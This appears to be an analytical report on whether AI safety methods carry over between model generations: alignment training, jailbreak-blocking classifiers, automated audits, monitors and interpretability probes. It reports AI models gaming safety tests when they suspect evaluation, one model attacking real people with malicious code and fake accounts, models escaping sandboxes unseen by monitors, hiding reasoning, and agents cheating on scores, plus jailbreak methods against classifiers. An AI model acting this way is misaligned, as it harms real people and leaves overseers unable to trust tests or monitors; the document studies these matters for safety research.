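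The results for Opus 5.5 were also mixed. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) compares it with its predecessor, Opus 5. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better and requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. In tests of agents without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic evaluated. If alignment training carried over as a whole, these measures should improve together. Instead, the results seem to depend on what the training for each release emphasised, and a developer could easily pick a measure that suggests steady progress.

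The figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published for successive models do not isolate the effect of a reused method either.

### The same recipe on a bigger model

Researchers who are not working to a production schedule can run a cleaner experiment by taking a training recipe developed on one model and applying it unchanged to another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, using recipes that AI agents had found.

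Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures in small open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. The failures included deception, making up claims, giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick (a jailbreak). Each agent proposed a method, trained the model with it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a second AI model checked their code for rule-breaking.

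The score on each benchmark was

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. For each failure, they combined the results of three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. These methods also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

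Chen and colleagues then used each chosen method to train a second model, between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the methods still worked for all ten failures. In six cases the second model was a bigger one from the same family, such as Google's Gemma with nine billion weights instead of two billion. In the other four it came from a different developer. A method that works on another company's model probably does not depend on details of the first one, so this is better evidence of carry-over than any comparison of production Claude models.

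This is still evidence about model size, since Chen and colleagues did not set out to compare a model with its successor. All the models were weak by current standards, and researchers already knew how to measure the failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning, so the doubt about Kutasov's experiment applies here too. They also note that benchmarks need adjusting for each model as the tasks become too easy, so part of the work has to be repeated with every generation even when the training method does not change.

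The agents' choice of methods offers some evidence over a longer period. They began each search by reading the literature and mostly settled on techniques that were already two or three years old. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals followed a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, training the model on its own answers in which it had not caved in. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers and also dates mostly from 2023. The old methods evidently still had some effect on much newer models. But the agents made the least progress on sycophancy, so an ageing method may carry over only in part. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a search on sycophancy, the score fell from 29% to 21%. That comparison rests on one run with the review and one without, and it is a rough measure of how much the field's earlier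 experience helped.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea on all seven, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents' best method closed 67% of the gap for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy, compared with 10% and 12% for the best human ideas.

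Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. In three of the seven areas, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though one round of corrections might have changed that. Anthropic's summary of the work gives 85% for the agents and 20% for the human researchers on deception. The 20% seems to be an average, because the best human idea there closed at least 51%.

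Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. If this holds for larger models, finding a new remedy for each generation could become much cheaper, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Carry-over would then matter less, because a developer has less need for last year's remedy if a new search takes two days.

### Sonnet 5 trains Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a production-scale model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent new training methods. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's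 full alignment training, closed 72%.

The search procedure carried over from tiny open models to a large commercial one, with some changes. Chen and colleagues replaced the public benchmarks with simulated conversations that probe for misbehaviour, and scored all ten failures together because fixing one can worsen another. The 65% figure is probably somewhat too high, since they chose the winner using the same audit that produced the score. It also covers only those ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to address many others.

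Chen and colleagues present this as an early look at a future in which each model helps to align a stronger successor. But the two models were close in capability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on a general index and the early Opus 4.8 scoring 158. A model only slightly weaker than the one it helps to align can presumably understand most of what that model does wrong.

Failures that nobody has a benchmark for are a harder problem. Some may be too rare or too mild in one generation to be worth measuring, and then become dangerous in the next. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from what developers knew about the current one, with past generations as the training examples. This would use experience with old models directly to prepare for new ones, but there are few generations to learn from, and the forecaster could learn only from failures that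 somebody eventually noticed.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) are more worried about relying on agents this way. They consider a plan in which AI agents build the safety case, the evidence-based argument that a model is safe, for each new generation of agents and gradually take over the research. They argue that this could lead researchers to believe a badly misaligned model is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues accept that this danger is greatest on tasks where people cannot easily judge the result, which is partly why they chose failures that had benchmarks. They still caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

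### Narrow contexts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less hopeful about alignment training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He points out that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. His team now spends much of its time finding out why such things happen.

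Kutasov and colleagues wrote seven months before Lindsey, and their paper contains evidence for and against his claim. The advice chats are the best counterexample, since training on conversation improved the model's conduct in situations where it acts alone. But other training in the same experiments had an effect only in situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model answers differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. This gap remained in Opus 4.5, even when the training included good answers about the model's values. Character training seems to attach partly to a name, as Lindsey's view would predict, and this weakness passed from one model to its successors.

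Both groups also draw on selected samples. Kutasov and colleagues report the techniques that worked best on three dilemmas and a finite set of audits, while Lindsey's team investigates cases in which something went wrong. Neither sample shows what share of alignment training generalises well. Lindsey's "often" is compatible with Kutasov's results if most training resembles the narrow kind and developers have to build the broader kind deliberately, with reasons and varied situations.

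If Lindsey is right about most current training, developers will have to add data for each new kind of work their models take on. The know-how for making such data could still carry over from one model to the next. Kutasov and colleagues needed only three million tokens of advice chats, and they expect newer models to be able to prepare such chats in fewer steps than Sonnet 4 did. The main difficulty would then be noticing the new kind of work in time, which Anthropic did not do with tool use before Claude 4.

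Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and mainly about Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is unlikely. This reasoning assumes that the earlier models' good record reflects how they behave outside the tests, and that whatever produced it will work again. Lindsey's observation weakens the first assumption. The report lists among its limitations that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which could undermine the second.

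## Classifiers that block dangerous requests

In addition to alignment training, Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI models that read a conversation and stop it if it turns to forbidden subjects such as making chemical weapons. Anthropic has published running costs, refusal rates and attack test results for several versions of these classifiers, so researchers can track the safeguard's cost over time, much as economists track the cost of chips.

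### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that begins with two lists in plain English, together called a constitution. (Anthropic's constitution for Claude's character is a different document.) For chemical weapons, one list has forbidden subjects, such as buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and the other has allowed ones, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers on every subject in the lists. The researchers filter out the failures, then add variety by translating and rephrasing the rest and combining them with known jailbreaks.

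The researchers train two classifiers on this synthetic data. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the model's answer as it appears and estimates after each token whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway. To cover a new danger, they edit the lists and generate new data.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype classifier system that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a successful attack. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

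Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and gave it a much longer list of allowed subjects. It protected an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, but raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The outside attackers had not targeted this version.

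The fall in refusals from 44% to 0.38% overstates the improvement, because the prototype's rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. That is still a large gain over 44%, but the choice of rules accounts for a good part of the difference between 1.74% and 0.38%.

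### Four designs compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

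The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This increased the computing the safeguard needed by 50%. To reduce it, they first ran a classifier that needed less computing and passed only about 10% of traffic to the stronger one. In the last design, they replaced this first classifier with a probe, a simple formula calculated from the activity inside the protected model, which needs almost no extra computing.

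The table gives their results for the four designs. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Protected model | Running cost (first design = 100) | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 |
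| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the rebuilt version of the 2025 design in the first row of the table to 0.05% for the new system. Anthropic reports an 87% fall, measured from 0.38%. The last design refused more requests than the two before it. Developers can also lower refusals by making the classifier less strict, but this lets more attacks through.

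The evidence on attacks is thinner because testers found few serious flaws. If the last design had been no better than the first, they would have found about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour about one time in twenty.

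Before testing the third design, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones to practise on and raised the top prize to $35,000. The practice and the bigger top prize should have helped the testers, so the newer designs may be better than the figures suggest, unless the new questions were harder. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

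### Fitting a learning curve

The compute needed to run the classifiers fell by a factor of about 43 between the second design and the fourth. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of 3 to an updated classifier, built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and run on more efficient software. Adding a first classifier that uses less compute contributed a factor of about 1.8, and the probe contributed a factor of about 8. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up, about 70% of the saving came from these two design changes and 30% from the better small model and software.

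Some of the redesign probably came from experience. In an intermediate project, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on an early version of the 2025 synthetic data. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% as much computing as the protected model. Without the earlier data and attack records, the researchers would have had to create their own. The better small model, Haiku 4.5, did not come from experience with safeguards, since Anthropic would have developed it anyway. Sharma and colleagues had found that classifiers get better as the models they are built from get bigger, so a stronger small model can improve a safeguard by itself.

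A learning rate calculated from these figures is not credible. If experience means total attack queries, it grew from 695,000 after the first design to 1,688,000 after the fourth, or 1.3 doublings, while the cost fell by 96.5%. This implies a learning rate of 93%, compared with about 20% for memory chips. If experience means the number of designs, it doubled twice, and the rate is 81%. Neither rate accounts for the second design costing more than the first despite the extra experience. Four data points, each from a different design and most from a different protected model or test, are not enough to separate the effect of experience from the effects of better design and cheaper computing.

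Classifier costs are also hard to compare over a longer period because developers report them as a share of the protected model's cost. The 23.7% figure was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for the new system is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a larger model. If the protected model cost five times as much to run, the same classifier's share would drop from 23.7% to under 5%, even if nobody had learned anything. Sharma and colleagues also calculated the 23.7% from Anthropic's list prices, so a price change would have altered it.

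More importantly, all these figures measure the burden of running a safeguard, whereas carry-over concerns the effort of getting a new model up to standard. Anthropic has not published a figure for that effort for each design. The nearest figure is the time outside testers spent, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate at 1,736 hours for the last design.

### What Anthropic could reuse

The method for making training data carried over to all four designs. Cunningham and colleagues again wrote rules, generated synthetic examples from them and trained classifiers on those examples. They used their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier without special training.

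Classifiers that read only text are also fairly easy to move from one protected model to another. The first design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second protected Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models affected their comparison much, because a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifier. OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, both from 2025, also begin with a fast filter that checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic such as biology. This suggests that OpenAI reused the approach, but it doesn't show how much work that saved on the second system.

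Lessons from attack tests also carried over. In the 2025 test, a bug in the surrounding software let users see up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a response, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues later listed end-to-end testing of the software among their main lessons, because a bug can defeat even a perfect classifier. They also used about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges to compare new classifiers.

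The probe is the part that Anthropic has to fit again for each protected model. It calculates a weighted sum of the numbers the model produces internally as it reads and writes, using weights learned by training the probe. Cunningham and colleagues developed the method on Claude Sonnet 4, then used it in the system for Sonnet 4.5 with a probe that reads that model's activity. The method worked on both models, but they did not test whether the weights from Sonnet 4 would have worked on Sonnet 4.5. They would also need to check the strictness settings and the balance between probe and classifier, which was 55 to 45 in the last design.

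The design change that saved the most money also tied the safeguard more closely to one model. The extra fitting probably costs little, because fitting a probe takes little computing and about a quarter of the training data was enough. Repeating the attack tests may cost more. The second stage could still use an old text classifier, but attackers might find requests that the new probe never passes to it.

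Automation may reduce that cost. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported on an automated attacker that the company had run against three generations of its classifiers for biological weapons. On eight questions for each generation, the attacker matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 cases within 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months. This is good evidence that a testing tool can work on successive versions of a safeguard, and it shows that attackers' methods can carry over too. Unlike a chip maker's defects, attackers learn, so a safeguard that stays the same becomes weaker.

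### When the protected model becomes more capable

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, shows that a new model can undo progress in reducing refusals. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, so at launch it blocked almost all biology requests to the model and sent them to the less capable Opus 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from experts, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85%.

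The improvement is large partly because the starting point was so strict. Anthropic had reused the method, but a mistake with a more capable model could do more harm, and the company had to work out again where to draw the line between harmless and dangerous biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after the update. In cybersecurity, Anthropic likewise gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, deliberately blocking more requests that were probably harmless. A rise in refusals from one model to the next can therefore reflect a stricter standard rather than a loss of know-how.

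An attack on Fable 5 also led to US export controls and the model's temporary withdrawal. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned in July with a new classifier that blocked the attack in over 99% of cases. This is a strong result against a known attack, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

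Anthropic has also tried a safeguard that doesn't require refitting a separate classifier. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to judge whether the conversation is potentially harmful. The same instruction can be used with the next model, and the researchers expect the judgements to improve as models do. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones.

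These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both classifiers overlooked. The assessment comes after the response, which makes it more useful for finding misuse than for preventing the first harmful answer. And because the same model both answers and judges, a trick that gets it to help might also lead it to classify the conversation as harmless.

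## Tests and interpretability tools built on earlier models

Developers inspect a new model mostly with tools that researchers built and checked on earlier ones. Some of these tools, such as a library of test scenarios, need only the model's answers, so a developer can run them on any model. However, a newer model may recognise them as tests and behave differently. Interpretability tools read the numbers inside a model. Researchers usually have to refit these tools for a newly pretrained model, because it represents the same idea with different numbers.

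### Reusing an automated audit

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the kind of audit Leike described. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario, such as one in which the model comes across private information that could clear somebody of blame. An auditor model simulates the tested model's users and tools, and judge models score the conversation for deception, cooperation with misuse and other behaviour. Anthropic says this lets researchers test an idea about a model with only minutes of hands-on work. Petri's first tests covered 14 leading models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

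To audit a successor with Petri, a developer only has to swap it in for the earlier model. This mostly saves the work of writing new scenarios. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a library of 181 scenarios, called seeds. Anthropic ran each seed with two auditors and gave every conversation to three judges, which produced 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores for each model.

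The library needed a lot of maintenance, though. Three months after the first release, 70 of the 181 seeds were new, and Anthropic's staff had revised the older ones by hand. The new seeds covered situations such as collusion between several models. Older models helped with this work. Anthropic suggests trying a draft scenario on a model that misbehaves more readily, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see whether the scenario can bring out the behaviour at all. A chip maker could check an inspection machine in the same way, on a wafer with known defects.

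Adding seeds also changes the scores, because a model's score depends on how many of the scenarios encourage misbehavior. Anthropic therefore treats a model's scores as meaningful only when compared with those of other models tested on the same version. In such comparisons, newer generations did better than their predecessors on most measures.

### When a model suspects a test

Part of that improvement could come from evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognizes it is being tested. When an old scenario catches fewer failures for this reason, there is no visible sign of a problem, because the software runs as before and the conversation looks normal.

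Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios less recognisable as tests. It distinguishes cues that come from the task, such as giving the model unusual authority, from cues in the surroundings, such as a user who behaves implausibly. Researchers often cannot remove the task's cues, because those are what tempt the model to misbehave, so Anthropic worked on the surroundings. It added specific names and places to the seed instructions, and moved the opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation, where they were less conspicuous. It also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model receives it, and sends unrealistic ones back to be rewritten.

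Anthropic tested these changes on ten models. For the Claude models, the revised seeds reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These figures count only cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic expected unwritten suspicion to have fallen too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

Greater realism also changed what the test measured. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when Anthropic's researchers read the conversations, they found that some had probably overlooked the better-hidden opportunities. A developer who compared scores from before and after the revision could mistake the drop for better behaviour.

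Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Petri 3.0 includes an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can run a test with the standing instructions and surrounding software the model has in real use. Developers may have to keep making such improvements, because models are getting better at recognising tests.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness can rise quickly from one release to the next. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The finding comes from Neo Research. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, it found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being tested. A developer or regulator who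 had checked a test suite on the previous Chinese models might have concluded that evaluation awareness was not a problem.

Anthropic measures test awareness in its own models partly with interpretability tools. An AI investigator uses these tools to review each audit conversation, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the model's internal state suggests that it thinks it is being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the suspicion affected a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous critic cheema (2026), reports that the share of conversations with such a score was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

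The highest figure comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. In 96% of episodes, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about AISI's latest results, which were announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

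The 96% and Anthropic's 43% measure different things. The 96% doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and act as it otherwise would. But such a high rate makes any change much harder to detect. A simple check is to compare the episodes in which the model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't. At 96%, only four episodes in every hundred fall in the second group, and these may be unusual in other ways.

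### What suspicion does to behaviour

A more direct check is to tell the model that it is in a test. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, sometimes adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took the shortcut.

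| Prompt | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 34% | 1.7-fold |
| With the added sentence | 53% | 7% | 7.6-fold |

The sentence hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. A developer comparing the two models would therefore find a modest improvement or a very large one, depending on whether the prompt included that line. Any test whose setting hints at the same information could have a similar effect. The experiment took only a few days, the table covers one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

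Hsu and Arnesen (2026), two OpenAI researchers, got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for substantially changed their success rates, raising them if the stated purpose was correct and lowering them if it was wrong. This may be consistent with peralice's result, because the sentence in that experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Or Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive to tests than the models Hsu and Arnesen studied.

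Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did worse in tests than in comparable real use, with the largest gaps in the models that most often misjudged what was being tested. Old tests can therefore make a new model look either safer or less safe than it is. OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly, which should help if its researchers can find enough real situations that resemble the tests.

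A model can also behave worse because it thinks nobody real is involved. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by getting malicious code into software that others would use. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

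AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

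This advice helps testers avoid dismissing a failure, but it does not help them interpret a good result. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether later models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. The same question applies to the fall from 39% to about 3% in Anthropic's sandbox test. It would help to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and run the test again, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that requires access to the model's internals.

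### Monitors that read what a model writes

Developers also monitor models during use, usually by having another AI model check their actions, the reasoning they write out as they plan, or both. Like a text classifier, a monitor that relies on written reasoning is easy to move to a new model, but it works less well if the new model writes down less of what it is doing.

AISI's researchers tested how much models could reason without writing it down by having them solve mathematics problems without showing any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's working would therefore miss much more of its reasoning. Newer models were also better at keeping information out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled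 to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the test does not show how often they would do this in ordinary use.

In another AISI experiment, models had to escape from a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

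In the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected. Monitoring was still useful, particularly where misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide. But experience with monitoring one generation of models may lead developers to overestimate how well the same monitor will work on the next.

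### Why a probe fits only one model

Interpretability tools could help with both problems because they don't rely on what a model writes. As a model reads each token, every layer inside it produces a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called the hidden state. A probe, such as the one in Anthropic's classifier system, is a weighted sum of these numbers:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

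The h values are the d numbers in the hidden state, and the w values are the probe's weights. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as true and false answers to the same questions, so that examples with the concept score higher than those without it. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can also add a direction to the hidden state to push the model towards a concept, which they call steering. They often calculate a steering direction by averaging the hidden states for each of two sets of examples and taking the difference, as *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes.

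A sparse autoencoder splits the hidden state into many features, ideally one for each recognisable concept. It is a small network with two steps. It calculates a strength for each of thousands of possible features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state:

hidden state ≈ (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

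A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately while using few active features. Researchers don't have to label any examples first, so it may find concepts they had not thought to look for.

Researchers fit both tools to the hidden states of one model. A hidden state is a list of numbers, and pretraining does not fix which number carries which information, so two models can represent the same concept in quite different ways. The lists may also differ in length and scale. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared three small models from different companies. The typical variance of one number in the hidden state was about 0.01 in Meta's LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma. A probe's weights and alarm threshold would be meaningless if researchers copied them from one of these models to the other. In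 this respect a probe resembles a photomask, which is made by a general method but fits only one chip design.

A sparse autoencoder takes far more work to refit than a probe. For Pythia-160M, a small research model whose hidden state has 768 numbers, a probe needs 768 weights, while a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features needs about 50 million and covers only one layer.

### Moving tools between related models

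Tools should carry over most easily to a model made by further training an earlier one, because its hidden states start out the same as its predecessor's. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders usually transfer between a base model and the chat model built from it. This is encouraging for releases such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google built on 3.7 Flash. But researchers still have to check the old tool, since it will run without an error message even if further training has changed how the model represents the concept the tool was built to detect.

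Newly pretrained models need a translation. Researchers give two models the same ordinary text, record the hidden states of both, and fit a formula that predicts one from the other:

new model's state ≈ M × old model's state + b

Here M is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. To use an old probe on the new model, they fit a second translation that converts the new model's state into the old model's terms, then calculate the score as before. To steer the new model, they translate the old steering direction into the new model's terms.

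Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this on pairs of small and large models from the same family, trained on the same data. The pairs were Pythia with 70 and 160 million weights, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 with two and nine billion weights. They trained the translations in both directions together so that each would nearly undo the other.

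To test a translation, the researchers let the smaller model process the text up to a middle layer, translated the result and let the larger model finish. The resulting loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was higher than the larger model's by 27% for Pythia, 11% for GPT-2 and 39% for Gemma. The translations therefore kept much of the information but lost some of what made the larger model better.

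On average over eight classification tasks, a probe transferred from the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger one as a probe trained on that model. Steering was less reliable. Translated directions meant to make the larger Gemma model answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for common languages.

After translation, the sparse autoencoders did better than random ones but clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model. Continuing to train a translated autoencoder on the larger Pythia model took 30% to 50% less computing than training one from scratch, including the computing used to fit the translation, when the goal was to explain about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. For autoencoders with few features, fitting the translation took more computing than it saved.

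This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring how much carry-over reduces the work of refitting. It counts only computing, not the time researchers spend working out what the features mean and whether they can rely on them. It also compares two sizes of one model, which is closer to a chip maker's shrink than to a new process.

### Different families and more capable models

Sadeghi and Becker's test was harder because their models came from three companies: LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. They fitted the translations on 12,800 pieces of neutral text, then moved probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to the other two.

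The measure of a probe is the chance that it scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and each model's own best probe reached 0.96 to 0.98. Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the margin over guessing. Translated steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the model's own direction, and did worse than the translated probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

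The loss for probes matters more than these percentages suggest if the probe has to work as a safeguard. Suppose the scores for texts with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width. A probe that scores 0.97, set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts, would then catch about 63% of the texts it is meant to catch. Sadeghi and Becker also report that a translated probe kept 65% to 79% of the distance between the two sets of scores, so at the same false-alarm rate it would catch only about 28% to 41%.

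Part of the loss comes from the translation, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text. Researchers could probably improve it by including more relevant examples. But they would need to know which examples are relevant to a concept in the new model, and for something like deception that may be the main difficulty.

Researchers can also train one tool on both models together. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features from two models' hidden states, with a separate direction in each model for every feature. If a feature's direction is large in one model and close to zero in the other, the concept may exist only in the first. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 for comparing models. Researchers have to train a new crosscoder for each pair of models, but it can help them decide which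 features of a successor to examine first.

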